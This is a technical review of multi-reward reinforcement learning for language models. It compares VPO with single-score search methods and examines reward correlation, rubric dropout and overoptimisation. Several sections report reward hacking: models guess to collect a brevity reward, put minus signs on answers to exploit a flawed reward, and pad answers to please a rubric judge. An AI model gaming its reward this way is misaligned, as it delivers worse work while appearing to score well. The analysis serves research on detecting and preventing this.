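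Only Maze has a conflict built into it. Each maze is a 9×9 grid with the start in one corner and the exit in the opposite one. Three to five gold tiles lie near one remaining corner, and three to five diamond tiles lie near the other. The maze generator finds the shortest route to the exit through the gold corner and the shortest through the diamond corner, then sets the step limit to the longer of the two plus seven. It discards any maze in which a route through both corners fits within the limit.

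A route that misses the exit scores zero on all four rewards. Any other route has the reward vector $(1, c_G, c_D, \ell)$, where $c_G$ and $c_D$ are the shares of gold and diamonds it collects and $\ell$ is the share of lava tiles it avoids. A route that avoids all lava and collects everything in the gold corner scores (1, 1, 0, 1), and the equivalent route through the diamond corner scores (1, 0, 1, 1). Under equal weights, both score 0.75. The prompt also describes a bonus tile that supposedly multiplies the other scores, but it is a decoy with no effect.

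On MuSiQue, EUREQA and ToolRL, one perfect answer earns full marks on every component, so the rewards don't compete in the sense used so far. Trade-offs exist only among imperfect answers. One EUREQA answer, for example, might get the first two names right and another the last three. Each beats the other under some weightings, but an answer with all five names right beats both. Variety helps on such tasks mainly because the model is unsure of the right answer and benefits from several different guesses. A single correctness score can also reward that kind of variety.

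### Training for search with a single score

Several methods train a model for search without using a reward vector. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward for one answer with a measure of how well several answers do together, such as pass@k or majority-vote accuracy. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) does the same for scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests a program passes, by maximising the expected best score among $k$ answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compare VPO with three methods of this general kind, all using the fixed weighting $w^*$.

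*Max@k*, the method of Bagirov and colleagues, bases each answer's advantage on its weight in an estimate of best@k. The experiments use groups of eight answers and $k = 4$, so the best answer has a weight of 0.50 and the next four have weights of 0.29, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.01. The bottom three have no weight, so the model loses little by trying something risky.

*MaxRL*, from Tajwar and colleagues (2026), divides the deviation of each answer's reward from the group mean by the mean instead of the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +7, compared with +2.47 under GRPO. If seven in eight are correct, each correct answer gets +0.14, compared with +0.35. MaxRL therefore gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves.

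*Multi-RLVR*, from Puri and colleagues (2026), has the model write three answers in one output, as VPO does. It removes duplicate answers, then sums the weighted scores of the rest to get the reward.

The table gives best@30 under $w^*$. The untrained models wrote one answer per sample.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Max@k | MaxRL | Multi-RLVR | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.436 | 0.593 |
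| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.776 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

VPO beats GRPO on all four tasks, by 0.161, 0.104, 0.043 and 0.027. The strongest single-score method achieves about 90% of that gain on Maze, 71% on MuSiQue and 72% on EUREQA, and does slightly better than VPO on ToolRL. However, VPO is first or a close second on every task, whereas a developer would not know in advance which single-score method to choose. Max@k is the strongest of these on three tasks but barely improves on GRPO on EUREQA, where Multi-RLVR is the strongest.

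With only three attempts, VPO isn't the best method on any of the four tasks. On MuSiQue, for example, VPO scores 0.742 and Max@k scores 0.757. This comparison draws three answers at random from all thirty, which breaks up the sets that VPO trained the model to write. If the sets stay together, VPO leads on Maze from two attempts onwards.

VPO's remaining lead over Max@k on MuSiQue, 0.030, is also about the same size as the variation between training runs. Each entry in the table comes from one run, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained VPO on MuSiQue again for two other experiments, and its best@30 was 0.860 and 0.847 instead of 0.832. A second GRPO run scored 0.767 instead of 0.728. VPO's lead over GRPO is larger than these differences.

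One result on MuSiQue favours VPO more clearly. When samples were scored only on answer F1, the best of thirty averaged 0.678 for VPO and 0.573 for Max@k. A developer who decided after training that only the answer mattered would therefore gain more from VPO than the scores under $w^*$ suggest. Some of this advantage may come from VPO making more varied guesses at a hard question, which could help even if there were no trade-off between answers and citations.

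Independent work with a single correctness score also produces answers that complement one another. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, train five adapters on one language model, and each adapter writes one of the five answers to a prompt. The training works as follows:

1. Each adapter writes an answer, and a checker marks it 0 or 1.
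2. If $m$ of the five answers are correct, the algorithm picks one of them at random.
3. That answer gets an advantage of $1 - m/5$, and the others get zero.

The reward has no term for variety. On Sudoku, pass@5 rose from 74.2% with a single adapter to 80.3% with five. Making the single adapter five times larger left pass@5 at 74.2%, so extra parameters don't explain the improvement. 44.0% of the puzzles were solved by exactly one adapter, and only 6.0% were solved by all five.

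Mahajan and colleagues also explain why independent samples are inefficient. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly among five kinds of solution. The probability that five independent samples include all five kinds is only $5!/5^5$, or 3.84%. With three samples and three kinds, it is 22%. In VPO, the model writes each answer with its earlier answers in context, so the answers are not independent. Max@k lacks this advantage, so some of VPO's lead over it may come from writing the answers in sequence rather than from the vector reward.

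### The Maze result

Maze should be the best case for the reward vector, and VPO's gain over GRPO is largest there. But no trained model matches the untrained model's 0.714 at best@30. The best of ten samples from the untrained model scores 0.596, about the same as the best of thirty from VPO. Training helps when there are few attempts, and with three, VPO scores 0.512 while the untrained model scores 0.341.

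Part of VPO's large gain over GRPO therefore comes from how much GRPO lost by collapsing to nearly the same result every time. VPO started from a worse position, because the untrained model's best@30 is only 0.334 when the prompt asks for three routes at once. Training raised this to 0.593.

The scores also give little sign that VPO's routes cover the conflict between gold and diamonds. Under equal weights, a clean gold route and a clean diamond route both score 0.75, so having both adds nothing. Under random weightings, one such route still averages 0.75, but the better of the two averages 0.875:

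$$\mathbb{E}[w_1 + w_4] + \mathbb{E}[\max(w_2, w_3)] = 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875$$

If VPO's pools regularly contained both kinds of route, its score should be up to 0.125 higher under random weightings than under equal ones. With six attempts, it scores 0.584 under random weightings and 0.576 under equal ones, a difference of 0.008. With three attempts, both scores are 0.512. The random-weight score averages over only 200 weightings, which could shift it by about 0.01, too little to hide a difference close to 0.125. Either the routes collected little treasure, or few groups of six contained good routes of both kinds.

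VPO's Maze pools are also diverse as measured by the average distance between the reward vectors of two routes, which is 1.006, compared with 0.671 for Max@k and 0.003 for GRPO. A mixture of successes and failures could produce VPO's figure without any trade-off. If 30% of the routes miss the exit and the rest all score (1, 0.2, 0.2, 1), the average distance is about 1.0.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest two reasons why VPO might do better even under $w^*$. First, the best sets under its objective contain different trade-offs. Second, an answer that scores badly under $w^*$ still gets some credit if it does well under another weighting, which could keep the model using more strategies during training, long enough to improve them. The Maze scores count against the first explanation on that task but are compatible with the second.

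### What the controls rule out

In one set of runs on MuSiQue, VPO scored 0.779 at best@3 and GRPO scored 0.741. Mismatched reward scales don't explain this gap, because GDPO did no better than GRPO in those runs.

VPO also trains on more graded answers, because each of its eight outputs contains three. To compensate, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues increased the outputs per prompt from eight to 24 for GRPO and GDPO. GRPO's score rose by 0.022 to 0.763 and GDPO's rose to 0.765, closing more than half of the gap to VPO. The researchers did not run Max@k with 24 outputs, but doing so might also close much of its 0.030 gap to VPO at best@30.

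In these MuSiQue runs, VPO's advantage shrank from 0.038 under $w^*$ to 0.026 under random weightings. It should have grown if it came from covering trade-offs. One likely reason it shrank is that VPO improves F1 most, and F1 has a weight of 3/7 under $w^*$ but an average weight of 1/5 under random weightings.

Random weightings alone brought GRPO no clear benefit with either three or thirty attempts. Tripling the outputs to 24 per prompt didn't change this. On MuSiQue, random weightings then scored 0.755 at best@3, compared with 0.763 for fixed weights.

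Asking for several answers isn't enough either. Multi-RLVR does worse than VPO on all four tasks and worse than GRPO on two. On MuSiQue, its pools are more varied than VPO's, with an average distance between reward vectors of 0.814 compared with 0.587, yet its best@30 is lower by 0.199. The sum in its reward may be part of the problem. Suppose the first answer is perfect. During training, an exact copy earns nothing but a version with one missing citation earns 6/7, so the model can raise its reward by writing flawed variants. VPO's reward depends only on the best answer under each weighting, so a flawed variant adds nothing.

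A higher sampling temperature makes any model's answers more varied. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.5 and measured best@30 again.

| Task | Method | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GRPO | 0.767 | 0.788 |
| | VPO | 0.847 | 0.865 |
| EUREQA | GRPO | 0.251 | 0.273 |
| | VPO | 0.285 | 0.287 |

On MuSiQue both methods improved by about 0.02, so the gap between them stayed the same. On EUREQA the gap fell from 0.034 to 0.014, which is below VPO's reported standard deviation of 0.018. A developer who already has a GRPO model could try this first, since it needs no retraining. VPO's variety also lowers its average single-answer score on MuSiQue, which is 0.66 compared with 0.735 for GRPO.

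On MuSiQue, VPO training increases the number of distinct, competent answers the model produces. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call an answer competent if it earns at least half of the maximum score under $w^*$. Among thirty samples per question, the untrained model produces an average of 0.88 competent answers with distinct reward vectors, compared with 1.09 after GRPO training and 2.44 after VPO training. They don't report this count for Max@k.

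None of these controls isolates the effect of the vector. Unlike Multi-RLVR, VPO takes the best score instead of the sum and uses random weightings instead of $w^*$. It differs from Max@k in its weightings and in writing several answers per output. Isolating the vector would require a run that uses VPO's format but takes the best of the three answers under $w^*$ alone, and no such run is reported. If it matched VPO, the vector would be unnecessary on that task. The LiveCodeBench results don't provide this comparison either, since the only other trained model there used GRPO.

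In an experiment with fewer random weightings, VPO's best@30 on MuSiQue fell to 0.688 with one weighting per prompt, but was 0.864 with four, as good as with 100. This doesn't settle the question either, because a single random weighting changes from prompt to prompt and so gives the model a noisy target, whereas $w^*$ would give it a stable one.

### UltraFeedback as the collinear case

The five UltraFeedback scores are nearly collinear. Suppose they are exactly so, with $r_j(y) = a_j z(y) + b_j$ for a single quality $z$. For a set of answers $S$, VPO's reward is then

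$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{y \in S}\big(a_{w_k} z(y) + b_{w_k}\big) = \bar a \,\max_{y \in S} z(y) + \bar b$$

where $a_{w_k}$ and $b_{w_k}$ are the weighted averages of the $a_j$ and $b_j$ under weighting $k$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages over all $K$ weightings. Standardising within the group removes $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The random weightings drop out, and VPO becomes ordinary training for the best of three answers.

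This objective ignores every answer in the set except the best. Sets with qualities of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) get the same reward, although their averages are 0.80 and 0.67. We therefore expect VPO's typical answer to be worse than GRPO's, and its best answer to be about as good as GRPO's best or better.

| Method | best@1 | best@10 | best@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
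| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| GDPO | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

The results fit this expectation. VPO's average answer is no better than the untrained model's, but its best of fifty is within 0.003 of GRPO's. VPO gains 0.076 from the extra samples and GRPO only 0.038 because VPO starts lower, so a large improvement from best@1 to best@50 is not a benefit in itself. The format could also contribute to VPO's low start, since its three answers have to fit in 3,072 tokens together.

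Collinear rewards alone may not explain why VPO failed here. Even with exactly collinear rewards, VPO still trains for the best of three answers, which could have raised its best@50 above GRPO's. Its best@50 was not higher, so training for search seems to have brought no benefit on this task, with or without a vector. The best of fifty samples from the GRPO model scores only 0.038 higher than a single sample, which suggests that there was little for a search to find. A Max@k run would help to confirm this, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not include one.

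### Correlation and gain

The next table compares the mean off-diagonal correlation with VPO's gain over GRPO at best@16. The last column shows the effective number of rewards, computed from the correlation under GRPO.

| Task | Correlation under GRPO | Correlation under VPO | Gain at best@16 | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUREQA | 0.03 | 0.03 | +0.036 | 4.98 of 5 |
| MuSiQue | 0.15 | 0.13 | +0.096 | 4.59 of 5 |
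| Maze | 0.37 | 0.39 | +0.161 | 2.84 of 4 |
| ToolRL | 0.62 | 0.86 | +0.027 | 1.86 of 4 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.82 | 0.95 | −0.004 | 1.36 of 5 |

The effective numbers are upper bounds, because they assume that every pair of rewards has the same correlation. For a given mean, any spread in the correlations increases the sum of their squares and lowers the effective number. If half the pairs on EUREQA had a correlation of 0.40 and the other half −0.34, the mean would still be 0.03, but the effective number would be 3.2 instead of 4.98.

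The two tasks with the highest correlations have the smallest gains, as the claim predicts. The rank correlation between the GRPO column and the gain is −0.6. But with five tasks, 21 of the 120 possible orderings would give a value at least as negative, so chance could easily produce this pattern. Without UltraFeedback, the rank correlation is only −0.2. Among the three tasks with the lowest correlations, gains increase with correlation, which is the opposite of the prediction. They are smallest for EUREQA, whose rewards are almost uncorrelated, and largest for Maze, which has the highest correlation of the three.

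Compared with the best single-score method instead of GRPO, VPO leads by 0.012 on EUREQA, 0.030 on MuSiQue and 0.016 on Maze, and trails by 0.002 on ToolRL and 0.004 on UltraFeedback. These figures use best@30, except for UltraFeedback, which uses best@50 and where Multi-RLVR was the only single-score method. The rank correlation is then −0.7, slightly closer to the prediction. This comparison is also more relevant because it removes much of the benefit of training for search. However, the differences are so small that another set of training runs could change their order.

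ToolRL does not fit a simple correlation threshold. Its rewards are strongly correlated, probably because a call to the wrong tool also loses the marks for argument names and values, yet VPO still gains 0.027 over GRPO's score of 0.924. That is 36% of the remaining possible improvement, close to the 35% VPO achieves on MuSiQue, although the correlations under GRPO are 0.62 on ToolRL and 0.15 on MuSiQue. On EUREQA, VPO achieves 5%. A task's difficulty and its room for improvement may matter more than correlation.

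In Maze, the average correlation can hide a conflict between two rewards. In the earlier example, where half the routes miss the exit and the rest divide evenly between gold and diamonds, gold and diamonds have a correlation of −0.33. But if the routes that reach the exit are also the ones that avoid all the lava, those two rewards have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.58 with both gold and diamonds. The mean of all six pairs is then +0.50. The measured mean of 0.37 is therefore compatible with a severe conflict between gold and diamonds.

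The correlations also pool answers across prompts, which is a problem for the GRPO models. GRPO's routes through a given maze are nearly all the same, so its 3,000 routes contain little more information than 100 would. The correlation of 0.37 therefore mostly compares different mazes, and it can't show whether a model had to choose between gold and diamonds within any one maze. The problem is almost as severe on MuSiQue, where GRPO's answers receive 1.33 distinct reward vectors per question.

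The correlations also come from trained models, so they can't be used to forecast gains. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe the association as an untested observation. We can reasonably expect little from a vector whose components are nearly identical, because the mathematics of the collinear case implies it, but the results do not show that lower correlations bring larger gains.

### An experiment that varies only the conflict

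There seems to be no independent replication of VPO yet. Mahajan and colleagues cite it, as does *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), but neither appears to rerun it. The nearest independent test of whether the separate scores matter comes from *GPDPO* (2026), a different method that trains on pairs of answers in which one Pareto-dominates the other. Ordering the answers by one combined score instead lowered accuracy. Unlike the main VPO comparisons, this one keeps the rest of the method unchanged, but it doesn't involve sets of answers.

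To find out whether conflict causes VPO's gain, one would need to vary the conflict without changing the task or its difficulty. A developer could do this by mixing each reward component with the deployment score:

$$r_j^{(\lambda)} = (1-\lambda)\, r_j + \lambda\, w^{*\top} r$$

At $\lambda = 0$ these are the original rewards, and at $\lambda = 1$ every component equals the deployment score, so the rewards are exactly collinear. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the rewards for a clean gold route on Maze change from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (0.875, 0.875, 0.375, 0.875), but their weighted sum under $w^*$ stays at 0.75. The weighted sum does not change for any answer, because the weights in $w^*$ add up to one.

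The rewards for GRPO and Max@k would therefore stay the same at every $\lambda$, and only VPO's would change. VPO would give a pair of clean gold and diamond routes an average reward of $0.75 + 0.125(1-\lambda)$, so the incentive to cover both would shrink linearly to zero as $\lambda$ rises to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, VPO would train for the best of three answers under $w^*$, which is the control missing from the published experiments.

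If the vector produces the gain, VPO's best@30 under $w^*$ should fall as $\lambda$ rises. If it stays the same, the gain comes from writing several answers in one output and rewarding the best. Using the untrained model's answers to measure the correlations and the value of knowing the weighting for each prompt would also show whether either predicts the size of the effect. Repeating the experiment on EUREQA, where one answer can be perfect on every component, would show whether the gain requires a conflict between the best answers.

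Each setting would need several training runs because scores vary between runs. If their standard deviation is 0.02, roughly as it was on MuSiQue, then with ten runs per setting the difference between two settings would have a standard error of about 0.009, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.03 but not one of 0.01. Testing five values of $\lambda$ would take 50 runs. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues estimate that their weight-conditioned run on Maze took about 8 GPU-hours. At that rate, the experiment would take about 400 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,850 for all the experiments they report.

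## What an extra reward adds

Developers often have to decide whether to add one more reward to a setup that already works, but few will pay for 50 training runs to learn whether conflict between rewards causes VPO's gain. The new reward might be a copy of an existing one, a second noisy measurement of the same quality, a step towards a harder goal, a competing aim, or a flawed measure that the model can exploit. Correlation with the existing rewards doesn't separate these cases, because a useful second measurement can correlate as strongly with an existing reward as a useless near-copy does.

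### Copies and second readings

Suppose a developer scores the word-count programs with weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on length. Program A, with scores of 1.0 and 0.2, gets 0.68, and program C, with 0.4 and 1.0, gets 0.64. Adding an exact copy of the length reward, with a weight of 0.4, raises A to 0.76 and C to 1.04, so C now scores higher than A. The copy only doubles the weight on length, which the developer could have done by changing 0.4 to 0.8.

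A second reading is different because it makes its own errors. Suppose two judges grade the same quality $z$, and judge $j$ gives the score $z + e_j$. If $z$ and the errors all have a variance of 1 and are independent, each judge's score has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the true quality. Averaging the two halves the error variance and raises the correlation to $1/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.82$. For $n$ judges whose errors have a correlation of $\kappa$ with one another, it is

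$$\text{Corr}(\bar r, z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \kappa + (1-\kappa)/n}}$$

Five judges with independent errors reach 0.91. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, two judges reach only 0.76, and no number of judges can exceed 0.82.

The correlation between two judges' scores doesn't determine how much averaging them will help. If true quality has a variance of 3 and the judges' errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, the scores correlate at 0.75. Averaging them then raises the correlation with true quality from 0.87 to 0.93. The scores also correlate at 0.75 if quality and each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and the errors correlate at 0.5, but in that case averaging raises the correlation with true quality from 0.71 to 0.76.

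Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used ensembles of reward models to score answers conservatively, for example by taking the lowest score any member gives. With PPO, this always outperformed a single reward model, and ensembles still helped with 25% label noise. But according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), different random seeds or models do not guarantee different errors. Ensembles whose members differ in pretraining are more robust than those whose members differ only in fine-tuning, but their members still share some failures, which averaging can't remove.

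### Steps towards a harder goal

If a model passes all the tests for a coding problem 1% of the time, a group of eight programs contains no success about 92% of the time, and GRPO gets no signal from such a group. A second reward, for programs that run without errors, can provide one. If the model earns this reward 20% of the time, about 83% of groups will contain both programs that run and programs that crash. If two of the eight run and none passes the tests, those two get advantages of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58, whatever weight the new reward has. The chain of coding rewards that Hu and colleagues used for CorrGRPO provides feedback in this way.

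This benefit disappears as the model improves. When 99% of programs run, only about 8% of groups contain a crash, and once every program runs, the reward has no effect.

Learning to earn an easy reward doesn't necessarily help a model earn a hard one. Tidy formatting, for example, does little to help it solve a mathematics problem. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. In one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it.

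Their remedy shifts weight towards rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. It raised accuracy to 60.7%, but format compliance was 70.2%, compared with 94.4% under equal weights. The damage also depends on the model, as DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 8.5% to 15.9% accuracy with equal weights.

### Competing rewards and easy rewards

Suppose a developer adds a competing reward for brevity. One answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity, and another scores 0.8 and 0.7. With a weight of $w$ on brevity and $1 - w$ on correctness, their totals are $0.9 - 0.6w$ and $0.8 - 0.1w$, so the shorter answer wins once $w$ exceeds 0.2. Training then favors an answer that scores 0.1 lower on correctness and 0.4 higher on brevity. That is the right result if the weight reflects how much the developer values brevity.

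An easy reward can reduce correctness far more than this, even when an answer could earn both rewards. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why with a simplified model of two strategies. Suppose guessing always gives a short answer, which is correct 10% of the time. Working through the problem gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. With equal weights, guessing earns a total reward of 1.10 on average and working earns 1.01. Training on the sum therefore favours guessing, even though it raises the total reward by only 0.09 and lowers accuracy by 81 percentage points. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to guessing from any starting point in this model. The proof covers any combination rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for earning just one.

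Lowering the weight on the easy reward doesn't reliably help, even if equal weights make guessing the better strategy, because standardisation cancels the weight in groups with no correct answers.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives the extra reward only for correct answers. With their settings, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 0.5, and a short correct answer 1. In the example, guessing now earns 0.10 and working earns 0.505.

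One set of runs tested this on mathematics problems with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. A separate set used a deliberately flawed reward, given for any negative final answer. The table shows pass@4 on held-out problems.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
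| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When trained on an equally weighted sum of rewards that included brevity, both models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens. Compared with training on correctness alone, TAG shortened answers by 33% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one, but lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 points.

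### Flawed rewards

The reward for negative answers shows how strong the incentive to exploit a flaw can be. About 5% of the problems have negative solutions. A model that solves 60% of problems honestly earns about 0.65 per answer under an equally weighted sum of the rewards. If it instead puts a minus sign in front of every positive result, it earns about 1.03, although only 3% of its answers are right.

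For the 1.7B model, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the flawed reward. In every case, nearly all answers ended up negative, and smaller weights only delayed the collapse. With TAG, adding the flawed reward made little difference compared with training on correctness alone (+0.013 for the smaller model and −0.002 for the larger one).

### Repeated criteria in a rubric

Most tasks have no checker as reliable as a mathematics answer key, so developers often have a language model score answers against a rubric. This amounts to adding dozens of rewards at once, including copies, useful second readings and flawed criteria.

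*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of prompts. For the 8B medical model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. After that peak, the model was learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

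Rubric Dropout tries to prevent this by changing the criteria at every step:

1. Drop a random fraction $f$ of the prompt's criteria, but keep at least three.
2. Score all answers to that prompt on the remaining criteria, so that they stay comparable.
3. Draw a new selection at the next step, and use the full rubric for evaluation.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement in $r$ criteria and dropout removes each one independently with probability $f$, it removes the whole requirement only with probability $f^r$. One of Yang and colleagues' rubrics, for a question about rolling a die, has 16 criteria, including three about the probability formula and its result of 1/2. Dropping eight of the 16 at random removes all three only 10% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards much the same behaviour. On a small set of saved science answers, dropping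 half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variance in the reward, compared with half if the criteria were uncorrelated.

Block Dropout therefore keeps or drops similar criteria together. Before training, it converts each criterion's text into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and links criteria whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. Linked criteria form a block, but the method splits very large blocks into single criteria.

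The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, as a percentage. The last column gives the gain from Block Dropout over independent dropout, with both at 50%.

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% | 50% | Gain from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
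| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

The gains from blocks are all positive, but most come from one run per method. Yang and colleagues trained only the 4B medical model twice with each kind of dropout. Independent dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, a difference larger than any gain in the last column. The +2.8 gain compares the later runs; in the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than independent dropout.

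Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. For the 8B medical model, the best score at any point in training was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout. A developer who could afford the stronger judge might do almost as well by stopping early. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differ most yielded 27.0%, which was worse than no dropout.

It is also unclear why dropout works. Before standardisation, it multiplies each answer's expected advantage by $1-f$, so a shortcut with a positive advantage still has one on average. But dropout makes the advantage noisier when an answer's score depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts, though they describe this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. When Li and colleagues tried dropout on three rewards, for correctness, brevity and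 negative answers, it did not protect correctness, and the models exploited both extra rewards.

### Dimensions within a rubric

A rubric's total can also rise while one of the qualities it measures gets worse. To detect this, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* uses GPT-5.4 to sort the criteria into broader dimensions, which for chat are instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. Each dimension gets its own score, and the total is a weighted average of these scores. If one dimension has 60% of the weight and another has 10%, raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.3 increases the total by 0.03.

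In the chat experiment, the total kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Dimensions can overlap, so the researchers also used Cholesky whitening to isolate what each one adds to those before it. By this measure, communication style and factual reliability both declined. The model was adding irrelevant or repetitive material that met more criteria, and its scores on criteria about conciseness fell.

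The proposed remedy treats each dimension as a separate reward and combines the rewards much as MO-GRPO does. The table compares it with Rubric Dropout for Qwen3-4B, using average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Method | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 67.41 | 79.56 | 40.71 | 53.76 |
| Dropout, 30% | 68.68 | 81.76 | 43.94 | 55.54 |
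| Dropout, 50% | 69.54 | 81.41 | 44.95 | 55.33 |
| Separate dimensions | 72.46 | 83.16 | 49.70 | 55.68 |

This is also an independent test of Rubric Dropout, which beat the whole rubric on all four benchmarks. Separating the dimensions helped more on chat and science than on medicine, where the training rubrics already spread their weight more evenly. Standardising the dimension scores was essential, because averaging the raw scores equally gave only 64.76 on Arena-Hard. The table has no error bars.

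Balancing the dimensions can't supply a quality that the rubric leaves out. The researchers therefore added a general preference score from a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. Much of this score repeats what the rubric already measures, so they placed it last in the Cholesky order to keep only what it adds. With one standardised rubric score $a$, a standardised preference score $b$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the whitened scores are

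$$u_1 = a, \qquad u_2 = \frac{b - \rho a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

At a correlation of 0.6, we would expect an answer with $a = 1$ to have a preference score of 0.6. If it does, $u_2$ is 0 and the preference score adds nothing. If its preference score is 1, $u_2$ is 0.5.

| Reward | Average Arena-Hard score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.41 |
| Preference only | 77.08 |
| Rubric plus preference | 78.12 |
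| Separate dimensions plus preference | 78.13 |
| The same, with Cholesky whitening | 79.58 |

The gain of 1.45 points from whitening may come from giving the preference score more weight rather than from removing the overlap. In the two-score example, $u_1 + u_2 = 0.25a + 1.25b$, so the preference score counts five times as much as the rubric. If the correlation exceeded 0.71, the rubric's effective weight would be negative. With several dimensions, the preference score's effective weight is at least 1 with whitening and exactly 1 without it. The preference score alone does much better than the rubric alone, so increasing its weight without whitening might produce the same gain, but the paper reports no such run. The researchers tested the combination only on chat, because they had no ready-made preference models for science or medicine.

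### Over-optimising a combination of rewards

Training too hard on a reward can make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this effect with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to combinations of rewards.

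In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text-quality metrics as a proxy for human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to predict the average from both rewards. The surface peaked at different reward values from those at which the average had peaked in the single-reward runs, which they attributed to correlation between the rewards.

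Moskovitz and colleagues used the turning points as targets and adjusted the weights during training to bring each reward to its target and hold it there. The joint targets worked better than the separate ones, and raising or lowering them by 10% made the results worse. The experiment shows that one can't set a safe limit for each reward in isolation. It is weaker evidence about correlation, because they studied one pair of rewards and did not vary their correlation.

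Later work found that constraints gave less protection. Li and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO, and with the brevity reward it scored only 0.140 and 0.222 at pass@4 for the two model sizes, no better than an equal sum of the rewards. Their version puts the constraint into a single reward, so it isn't an exact test of the original algorithm. Adding a second reward can still help. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding a human-preference reward to an automatic check that the requested objects appear delayed reward hacking and made it less severe, though the shortcuts could still come to dominate with enough training.

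### Keep, merge, gate or drop

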